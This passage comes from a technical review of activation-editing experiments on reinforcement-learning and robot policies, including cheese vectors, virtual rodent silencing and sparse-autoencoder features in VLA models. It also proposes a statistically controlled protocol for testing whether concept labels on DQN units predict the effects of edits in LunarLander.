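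In another set of edits, Mini and colleagues changed all 128 channels at once. They calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations in a maze without cheese from those in the same maze with cheese. In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it made no difference. Adding a "top-right vector" drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

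The size of these effects is weak evidence about a DQN's penultimate layer, because the maze network chooses actions from probabilities and has many layers after the edited channels. But an edit to a DQN's penultimate layer can also change behaviour in only one direction. If the Blackjack agent already sticks on a hand, adding a vector that favours sticking doesn't change its action, while subtracting the vector may make it hit. An experimenter who only added the vector could wrongly conclude that it has no influence.

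Body position and current activity affected the results in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019). The paper describes a simulated rat with 38 controllable degrees of freedom and a recurrent network that learned four tasks. The network has a "core" module, which learns to predict reward, and "policy" layers, which produce the movements. In one task, the rat has to touch an orb with a forepaw, then again 800 milliseconds later. Agents from two training runs developed habits for reaching the orb, such as a spinning jump.

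Merel and colleagues silenced units by clamping them to a mean value, choosing those whose activity changed most during these movements. Silencing 64 of the 128 units in the final policy layer disrupted the spinning jump. When they silenced units in the core instead, the rat could still jump but sometimes missed the orb. This fits the idea that the policy layers produce movements and the core helps direct them. However, 64 units is half the layer, and comparing layers doesn't show whether silencing 64 other policy units would have had the same effect.

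They also tried to trigger a spin by replacing the network's activity with the average sequence recorded during natural spins. This worked in some attempts, depending on the rat's posture and what it was doing, and was more reliable in layers closer to the output. Stimulating the core rarely caused a spin, but sometimes caused dashes like those the rat makes when searching.

The rodent's network has a memory, so an edit can affect later steps through that memory as well as through the rat's new position. A DQN has no such memory, so an edit affects later steps only through the states it leads to. In both cases, the result of an edit depends on the current state. For a DQN's penultimate layer, the experimenter can calculate in advance whether an edit will change the action in a given state, but not which states the edited agent will encounter.

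### Features selected for one event, with broad effects

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (May 2026), Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues ran a larger experiment to test whether features that seem to belong to particular events have specific effects. They edited two networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. OpenVLA produces each movement as a series of discrete tokens. π0.5 has a backbone that processes the images and text, and an "action expert" that generates continuous movements.

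Jin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features in both networks. They used the path of the robot's hand to locate events such as grasping and releasing, and selected features whose activity changed at those moments. In simulated tasks, they set one feature to zero throughout each run and measured how often the robot succeeded. They compared the selected features with randomly chosen live features, meaning those active in at least one run. The table gives the success rates.

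| Part of the network | No edit | Event-selected feature at zero | Random live feature at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | about 97% | 94.2–96.0% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 89.3% |

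In OpenVLA and the action expert, the features selected for their link to events clearly mattered more than random ones. But in the action expert, features selected only for high average activity lowered success at least as much, to 0.0–0.2%. Jin and colleagues therefore interpret these results as "broad causal sensitivity" rather than evidence that each feature serves a particular event. In OpenVLA, features selected for high average activity lowered success only to about 64%, so the link to events did help identify influential features there.

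Jin and colleagues also tested whether a feature matters more in the task it came from. For each network, they took the top feature for each of 30 events and suppressed it in the task where the event occurred and in a different task. They only partly suppressed the features in the action expert, because setting them to zero would have made nearly every run fail.

| Network | Fall in success, same task | Fall in success, different task |
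|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 17.8 points | 17.3 points |
| π0.5 action expert | 24.0 points | 26.9 points |

The effects were almost the same in both tasks, which is evidence against features that serve a single task. It doesn't rule out a feature for a type of event, such as grasping, because most of the tasks involve grasping something. Jin and colleagues suggest this explanation. An experimenter could test it by suppressing a "grasp" feature and checking whether the robot fails to grasp but still reaches and releases normally.

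Editing one feature at a time can fail to reveal a distributed representation. In the backbone, no single feature had much effect, but setting 16 random active features to zero at layer 0 lowered success in one group of tasks from 97.8% to 8.0%.

One comparison is closer to the unit edits someone might make in a DQN. In layer 17 of the action expert, Jin and colleagues suppressed a selected feature to 0.6 of its activity and made changes of equal size along other directions. Success fell from 99% to 77% when they suppressed the feature, to 83% when they changed a single unit (one coordinate of the hidden state), and to 89% when they changed a random direction. Editing a single unit can therefore affect this network's behaviour, but an equally large change along a random direction also lowered success considerably.

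### How long the edit stays on

Jin and colleagues also varied how long an edit lasted, which is directly relevant to whether its effects build up over an episode. They chose 12 tasks and, for each, 15 starting positions from which the unedited π0.5 had succeeded. They set one selected feature in layer 17 of the action expert to zero for part or all of the run.

| When the feature was zero | Average success |
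|---|---|
| Final 10 steps before the usual completion time | 83.9% |
| Final 30 steps before the usual completion time | 71.1% |
| An earlier period of 30 steps | 58.3% |
| Whole run | 16.7% |
| Final 30 steps, with a random feature instead | 91.7% |

Longer edits did more damage on average. Editing in the earlier period also did more damage than editing in the final one. This could be because errors grow over time, or because Jin and colleagues chose the earlier period as the one where the feature was most active, so setting the feature to zero was a larger change.

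When the edit stayed on for the whole run, the robot failed every time in ten of the tasks and succeeded every time in the other two, a split that the average hides. In one task, it succeeded in every run with either 30-step edit but failed in every run with the full-length edit. Either small disturbances built up, or the feature mattered at a moment that neither 30-step period covered. Testing 30-step edits at different points across the whole run would help tell which explanation is right.

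Another result from OpenVLA shows that a very small error can cause failure when it occurs at every step. At layer 16, the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction accounted for 99.9% of the variance in the activations. When Jin and colleagues replaced the activations with this reconstruction throughout each run, success fell from 68% to 0%. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement from 256 discrete values, so a small error can change the choice. In typical failures, the robot's movements shrank almost to nothing. The camera image then stayed the same, so the network kept choosing not to move. π0.5, which uses continuous movements, still succeeded in at least 95% of runs with the same kind of replacement.

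A DQN also chooses between discrete actions, so it may be vulnerable in the same way. If a small edit changes the action in a state with a small gap, and the new action leaves the agent in such a state, it will keep changing the agent's choice.

### What total reward misses

A drop in total reward doesn't show that an edit was specific, because almost any damage to the network lowers it. In CoinRun, the only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, and the buzzsaw edit lowers the average reward by about 12%. Random damage could have lowered it by the same amount. The evidence that the edit was specific comes from counting failures by cause. Success rate has the same limitation, since a random feature in layer 5 of π0.5's action expert lowered it by 23 percentage points, more than the event-selected features did in OpenVLA.

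Reward can also barely change when an edit changes behaviour, because an unintended action reduces the return only slightly where the action gap is small. In LunarLander, for example, where a score of 200 counts as a solution, an edit that added 100 frames of firing a side engine would lose only 3 points for fuel, unless the extra firing also worsened the landing.

A successful edit should sometimes lower the reward. The maze agent earns reward only for reaching the cheese, so it earns none if an edit sends it elsewhere. In the tests that targeted every square, the maze had no cheese, so every run would have earned zero however well the edit worked.

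Reward is also a noisy measure. Suppose an edit makes the Blackjack agent stick on 14 against a nine, which lowers the expected reward by 0.112 each time. If we count only hands dealt as 14, this situation arises once in 169 hands, so the average reward falls by about 0.0007 per hand. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 0.95, so an experimenter would have to play roughly 16 million hands with each agent before the difference reached two standard errors. Running the edited network once on that hand would show the changed action.

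The five experiments used measures that were closer to the behaviour in question.

| Agent | Behaviour measured | Why reward or success alone would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | which obstacle caused each failure | any damage makes the agent miss more coins |
| Maze | action where the routes split, and probability of the path to the target | the agent earns nothing for reaching a target without cheese |
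| Sokoban | whether the agent solved the level by the intended route | both routes solve the level |
| Virtual rodent | whether a movement occurred, and whether it reached the orb | a missed orb can result from a bad jump or a badly aimed one |
| Robot policies | height of a lifted object, and path of the robot's hand | a robot can complete the same task with different movements |

In robot experiments, success rates don't always reflect changes in how the robot moves. Jin and colleagues set selected features in OpenVLA to zero and compared the path of the robot's hand with that in the unedited run. Even when both runs succeeded, the paths differed by an average of 4.47 cm, compared with 1.84 cm for random features. In π0.5, amplifying one feature by 50% made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, but it still completed the task in all 30 trials.

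A more precise measure does not by itself establish what a feature represents. Jin and colleagues had picked at random the feature that raised the bowl by 6.1 cm. They later tested another feature, selected for its link to events, on 30 new starting positions. Amplifying it by half raised the lift by 0.9 cm compared with no edit, and by 2.2 cm compared with amplifying a random feature. They then gave the robot an unrelated instruction, to see whether amplifying the feature could produce a lift that the instruction did not call for. The unedited robot still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 runs, and amplifying the feature did not increase the lift. The edit could adjust a movement the robot was already making, but there was no evidence that it could start one.

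## How to design an intervention test and read its result

LunarLander is a good environment for the test that is still missing, in which a researcher edits a concept-labelled unit in a DQN and follows the agent through whole episodes. The network has fewer than 10,000 weights, the simulator is free, and Jiang and colleagues have published their code. The protocol below uses unit 5 as its example. The main term of that unit's label is "horizontal position above 0.23", and Jiang and colleagues list units 5, 29 and 41 as the three strongest contributors to firing the left engine.

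### From a label to a saved prediction

Jiang and colleagues used 100,000 steps of play to place the cuts between concepts, and a separate 10,000 states to label the units. An intervention test needs a third set of states that was not used for either purpose. The experimenter should split the data by episode, because consecutive states are so alike that a random split would put near-copies of the labelling states into the test.

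The experimenter then settles on a label and does not change it, whatever the test shows. Jiang and colleagues print only the main term of unit 5's formula, so settling its label means rerunning the search and writing down every threshold.

A label describes when a unit is active, so it gives a predicted action only in combination with the output weights. From the labelling states, the experimenter calculates the unit's average activation when the label is true and its average when the label is false. Let φ̂ᵢ(s) be whichever average applies in state s. If the edit sets the unit to v, the predicted Q-values are

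Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) + w(a, i) × [v − φ̂ᵢ(s)]

and the predicted action is the one with the highest value. This is the exact formula for a unit edit, except that an estimate based on the label replaces the measured activation.

The experimenter saves a predicted action for every test state before making any edit. If the prediction is the main engine and the lander fires its right engine, the prediction has failed, even if the right engine seems sensible in hindsight.

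### Choosing states and edits

The experimenter collects test states by running the unedited agent on new episodes and taking one random state from each. Whether an edit changes the action depends on the action gap, so a random sample could consist mostly of states where almost any edit works, or almost none does. To prevent this, the experimenter sorts the states into four groups by action gap, using the quartiles of the action gap in the labelling states as boundaries. The experimenter then draws 100 states for each combination of gap group and label value (true or false), for a total of 800.

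This sample contains a larger share of label-true states than ordinary play does, so an overall accuracy rate should weight each group by how often it occurs in ordinary play. Suppose the label is true in 10% of ordinary states, and the predictions are right in 70% of label-true states and 98% of label-false states. The unweighted average is 84%, but the weighted rate is 95%. The results should also include the separate rates for the two groups, because the overall rate doesn't show that the predictions are less accurate when the concept is present.

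In label-true states, the edit sets unit 5 to zero. In label-false states, it sets the unit to its activation in a randomly chosen label-true state from the labelling set. Both values occur in play. Setting the unit to 100 would change nearly any decision through its output weights, so the change would not be evidence about the label.

Two checks will catch most programming errors, such as editing the wrong layer or editing before the ReLU. First, setting activation i to v must change each Q-value by w(a, i) × [v − φᵢ(s)], apart from rounding. Second, replacing all 64 activations with those from another state must reproduce that state's Q-values.

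### Running whole episodes

Next come 200 pairs of episodes. Both episodes in a pair use the same random seed, so the two landers start with the same push. One agent is unedited, and the other has unit 5 held at zero from the first step to the last. The experimenter saves three predictions in advance:

- the edited agent fires its left engine less often while the lander is to the right of 0.23;
- its choices elsewhere stay the same;
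- the lander spends more time to the right of 0.23, if Jiang and colleagues are correct that the unit triggers a correction from that side.

At every step of the edited run, the program also records the action the unedited network would have chosen in the same state. Comparing the two choices gives a count of off-target changes in the states the edited agent reaches, and separates them from changes that occur only because the lander is somewhere else.

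### What the label adds to the weights

Anyone who has measured a unit's activation can calculate the result of an edit without the unit's label. The label can therefore help only when the activation is unknown, for example when someone wants to know in advance which parts of a flight an edit will affect. A fair test withholds the measured activation, and its most important comparison is between an estimate of the activation made with the label and one made without it.

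| Prediction | Estimate of the unit's activation |
|---|---|
| Weights only | its average in labelling states with the same greedy action |
| Weights and label | the same average, taken separately for label-true and label-false states |
| Exact calculation | the measured activation |

The weights-only estimate accounts for the greedy action because a unit that favours the left engine tends to be active when the agent chooses the left engine. Using the unit's overall average would make the label look better than it is.

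For example, suppose that among states where the agent fires its left engine, a unit has an activation of 4 when its label is true and 0 when it is false, and each case occurs half the time. The unit's weight for the left engine is 0.5 higher than its weight for the main engine, and the other two actions have much lower Q-values. Setting the unit to zero then lowers the gap between the left and main engines' Q-values by 2.0 when the label is true and leaves it unchanged when the label is false. The weights-only estimate uses the mean activation of 2, so it predicts a fall of 1.0 in every state.

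| Label | Gap, left minus main | Weights only | Weights and label | Actual action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 1.5 | left | main | main |
| true | 0.6 | main | main | main |
| false | 0.6 | main | left | left |
| false | 1.5 | left | left | left |

Adding the label raises the number of correct predictions from two to four. If every gap had been above 2.0, both methods would have correctly predicted "left" every time. If the weights alone predict the changed actions as well as the weights and label together, the label does not help control the network, however well it fits the unit.

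### Other comparisons

To check whether the result depends on unit 5 in particular, the experimenter makes the same edit to a random unit with a similar firing rate, average activation and differences in output weight between the actions. The predictions remain those made for unit 5. If they come true just as often, unit 5's label does not explain their success. The experimenter should exclude units whose activity also fits the label, since a second unit with the same concept ought to produce the same result.

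With only 63 other units to choose from, there may be no close match for unit 5. An alternative is to keep unit 5's weights but subtract the contribution it makes in another, randomly chosen state. The changes to the Q-values then have the same sizes on average but are unrelated to the lander's position. Some of these edits are equivalent to giving unit 5 a negative activation, so a closely matched real unit is better if one is available.

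An edit of equal size in a random direction shows how easily any disturbance changes the action. In the penultimate layer, its typical effect can be worked out in advance. Let Δw be the list of 64 differences between the output weights for two actions. An edit of size d to unit i changes the gap by d × |Δwᵢ|. An edit of size d in a random direction has a root-mean-square effect of

d × ‖Δw‖ / √64

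which is d times the root mean square of the 64 differences. The unit therefore beats a typical random direction whenever its own weight difference is larger than that average. Passing this comparison shows that the unit has fairly large weights, and it would pass equally easily with a wrong label.

To test a rival label, the experimenter makes the same edits to the same unit and compares two sets of predictions. Only states where the two labels disagree can separate them. Unit 41 is a good candidate because its full formula has a simpler rival. The formula is true if any of these holds:

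- the lander is high;
- it is moving right faster than 0.48;
- its right leg is off the ground, and either its angular velocity is below zero or its horizontal velocity is between −0.34 and 0.48.

Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a "high-energy" state. But a slow, low lander also satisfies the formula if its right leg is in the air, so "the right leg is off the ground" may describe the unit just as well. The formula is false and this rival label is true when the right leg is in the air and the lander is low, is drifting left faster than 0.34, and has an angular velocity of zero or more. A random sample may contain few such states, so the experimenter should collect them deliberately.

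### Controls in two recent experiments

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation*, studied language models trained by reinforcement learning to play Tic-Tac-Toe. They built 100 pairs of boards that differ only in the position of one opposing piece but have different best moves. While the model processed one board, they took its activations at the point where it gives its answer and replaced them with those from the other board, the donor. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model play the donor's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 10 without the edit. The same edit at layers 13, 17 and 21 left the model's behaviour unchanged.

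As a further control, Nagar and Tan used an unrelated board as the donor, which moved the choice in only 12 cases. They conclude that the donor board's specific content causes the effect. But their appendix describes the 12 cases as transfers of "that board's move", which is ambiguous. If it means the best move on the original paired board, 12 is close to the unedited rate of 10 and the control supports their conclusion. If it means the best move on the unrelated board, the result is puzzling, because a layer that holds the decision should usually transfer that move too, at least when the square is free. For each control in LunarLander, the experimenter should state exactly which action counts as a success.

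Nagar and Tan replaced the model's whole internal state at one position, which locates the decision but doesn't test a concept. Another of their experiments tested the concept of whose turn it was. A linear classifier could identify this perfectly from a middle layer, yet adding the direction that separates X's turns from O's turns never made the model switch from one player's moves to the other's, at any of six layers. Very large random edits did disrupt the output, which rules out the explanation that the concept edits failed because they weren't reaching the rest of the computation.

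Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, used two edits that act as controls for each other. Their agent moves through a 10 by 10 maze and sees only the 3 by 3 block of squares around it. It keeps its memory when it returns to the start, so it can improve on later attempts. Li and colleagues copied the memory from a run that had settled on a good route and identified the directions in it that correlated most strongly with the route's shape. One edit randomised those directions, and the other randomised all the rest.

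| Memory at the start | Typical steps to settle on a good route |
|---|---|
| Empty | 250 |
| Full copy | 50 |
| Copy with only the route-related directions kept | 50 |
| Copy with only the route-related directions randomised | 250 |

Randomising most of the memory did no visible harm, so noise alone cannot explain the loss in the last row. The figures are histogram peaks, and Li and colleagues report no statistical test of the differences, but a fivefold change is hard to dismiss.

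The experiment shows that these directions carry something the agent needs, but not that they encode the shape of the route. To test whether they do, an experimenter could copy the activations along only these directions from a run in which the agent had settled on a different route through the same maze. If the directions encode the route's shape, the agent should take that other route.

The same pair of edits would work in LunarLander. The experimenter could keep all the units with labels about horizontal position and give every other unit its value from a random state, then do the reverse. If the position labels are right and complete, the agent's choice between the left and right engines should depend on the lander's horizontal position after the first edit but not after the second.

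### Measuring how well the predictions did

Suppose the experimenter makes 400 edits. The saved predictions say that the action will change in 100 cases and stay the same in 300.

| Prediction | Predicted new action | Some other new action | Action unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change (100) | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| No change (300) | – | 12 | 288 |

The rate of predicted flips is the share of predicted changes that happened as described, here 80%. The rate of off-target changes is the share of all edits that led to a new action nobody had predicted, here 17 out of 400, or about 4%. Agreement is the share of all edits where the prediction was right, here 368 out of 400, or 92%.

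The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "no change" would have been right in 303 cases, or 76%. The explanation makes about a third as many errors as that constant guess. In a sample where edits rarely change the action, the constant guess could be right 99% of the time.

A fourth measure is the average error in the predicted change of the gap. It can detect errors that don't affect the action. If the explanation predicts that the gap will fall by 2.0 and the gap falls by only 0.1, the agent may keep its action under either change, but the explanation was badly wrong about the unit's influence.

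All these numbers depend on the edits included. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, build this into their definition. They look for a simple causal model that summarises a complex one. Let τ translate the variables of the complex system into those of the simple model, and let ω translate the interventions. The two models are interventionally consistent if, for every intervention i,

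τ(complex system after i) and (simple model after ω(i)) have the same distribution.

Intervening and then summarising should give the same result as summarising and then intervening. An exact match is rarely possible, so Kekić and colleagues minimise the average mismatch over interventions drawn from a stated distribution.

In one set of experiments, researchers added a small random shift to every action throughout an episode and learned which patterns of states and actions best explained the changes in total reward. They found that one agent that swings up a pendulum did better swinging clockwise than anticlockwise, even though the task is symmetrical. Such shifts suit continuous actions. For discrete actions, the researchers suggest perturbing the continuous quantities the policy uses to select an action. Editing a penultimate unit in a DQN is a perturbation of this kind because it shifts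 the Q-values.

For unit 5, τ would indicate whether the lander is to the right of 0.23 and which engine fires. The translation ω would turn "unit 5 set to zero" into "the agent acts as if the lander were not to the right of 0.23". If the mismatch is 1 for a wrong predicted action and 0 for a right one, the average mismatch is 1 minus the agreement. Adding many tiny edits would lower the average mismatch without improving the explanation, so the experimenter has to choose the distribution of edits in advance.

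Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, add a tolerance. They call an explanation faithful, for a given family of interventions and a tolerance ξ, if

|actual change in output − predicted change in output| ≤ ξ

and if training has prepared the model for the interventions. For edits to internal concepts, this means staying within activation values seen in the data. For a Q-network, a natural tolerance is the predicted margin, the amount by which the predicted action's Q-value exceeds the next highest after the edit. If the error in every gap is smaller than this margin, the predicted action must be right.

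Madsen and colleagues also distinguish causal faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation captures a variable's effect, from semantic faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes the variable. Leakage, where a concept carries information beyond its name, is a failure of semantic faithfulness only, because the explanation may still correctly predict the effect of changing the variable.

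A model whose concepts add up to its output satisfies the agreement condition with ξ = 0. A DQN's penultimate layer does too, whatever labels its units have, so a low error is evidence for a label only if the prediction used that label to estimate the activation.

### How many tests are enough

The four published tests changed the input, so they are not evidence about unit edits. But they are a useful example of how little four successes can show. If an explanation is right in a proportion p of cases, the chance of n successes in n independent random tests is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

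lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 4 the bound is 0.47, so four successes in four random tests are compatible with an explanation that fails more than half the time. The next table gives the number of tests needed to show, with the same confidence, that an explanation has at least a given reliability.

| Reliability to be shown | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
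| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

For the rate of predicted flips, only edits where the explanation predicted a change count towards these totals. The experimenter also has to choose the number of tests beforehand, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes the test too easy to pass.

Successes in hand-picked states are even weaker evidence that an explanation works. If an explanation works in only 20% of states, four random tests would all succeed with a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But someone who tried ten states for each of four units and reported the best one for each would have a 63% chance of reporting four successes. Jiang and colleagues do not say how they chose their test states, so the bound of 47% doesn't apply to their results.

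The formula also assumes independent tests. If an experimenter takes m states from each episode, and the results within an episode have a correlation of ρ, then n states are worth only about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 100 states from each of 100 episodes and ρ = 0.3, the 10,000 states are worth about 326. Taking one state per episode avoids the problem.

The label's predictions and the control's should be tested on the same states. The informative states are those where one prediction succeeds and the other fails. If the label's prediction succeeds in nine out of ten such states, two equally good methods would give the label a result at least that good about 1% of the time (11/1,024). For the paired episodes, about 155 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in the predicted direction (at the one-sided 5% level), so the planned 200 should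 be enough to detect an effect that small.

Testing many units also risks false positives. If none of 64 labels were useful, about three would still pass a test at the 5% level. The experimenter should either choose a few units in advance or require stronger evidence for each.

### Why one network is not enough

Testing whether the labelling method is reliable requires several networks trained from different random seeds, because even thousands of edits to one network can only establish what that network's units do. Madsen and colleagues point out that two models with the same accuracy can produce contradictory explanations for the same input.

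Unit 5 in a new network does not correspond to unit 5 in the old one, so the experimenter has to repeat the whole procedure, including the cuts, the labels and the choice of units. Suppose the rates of predicted flips in five networks are 95%, 90%, 40%, 92% and 30%. An experimenter who trained only the first network would have recommended a method that fails badly on two of the five.

Each network then counts as one result. If the label-based predictions beat the weights-only predictions in all five, the probability that this happened by luck is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. With four networks it would be about 6%, so you need at least five to pass this test at the 5% level.

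### What each pattern of results means

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The label fits new states, but editing the unit does not change the action as predicted | The unit detects the concept but does not control the action alone. The gap changes show whether it has any influence, and editing a group of units may work. |
| The unit edit works, but so does editing the random unit | The agent's decisions are easy to change in these states, so the result is not evidence for the label. |
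| Weights alone predict the changes as well as weights and label together | The unit affects the action, but the label adds nothing to control. |
| A rival label predicts the changes equally well | The unit affects the action, but the tests have not identified its concept. |
| Single decisions change as predicted, but episodes do not | The label supports control of one decision at a time. The agent may be correcting the changes, or reaching states where the predictions fail. |
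| Everything succeeds in one network but not in others | The label is useful for that network, but the labelling method is unreliable. |
| Everything succeeds in several networks, and the label beats every comparison | The labels are faithful enough to steer agents of this kind, for the edits and states tested. |
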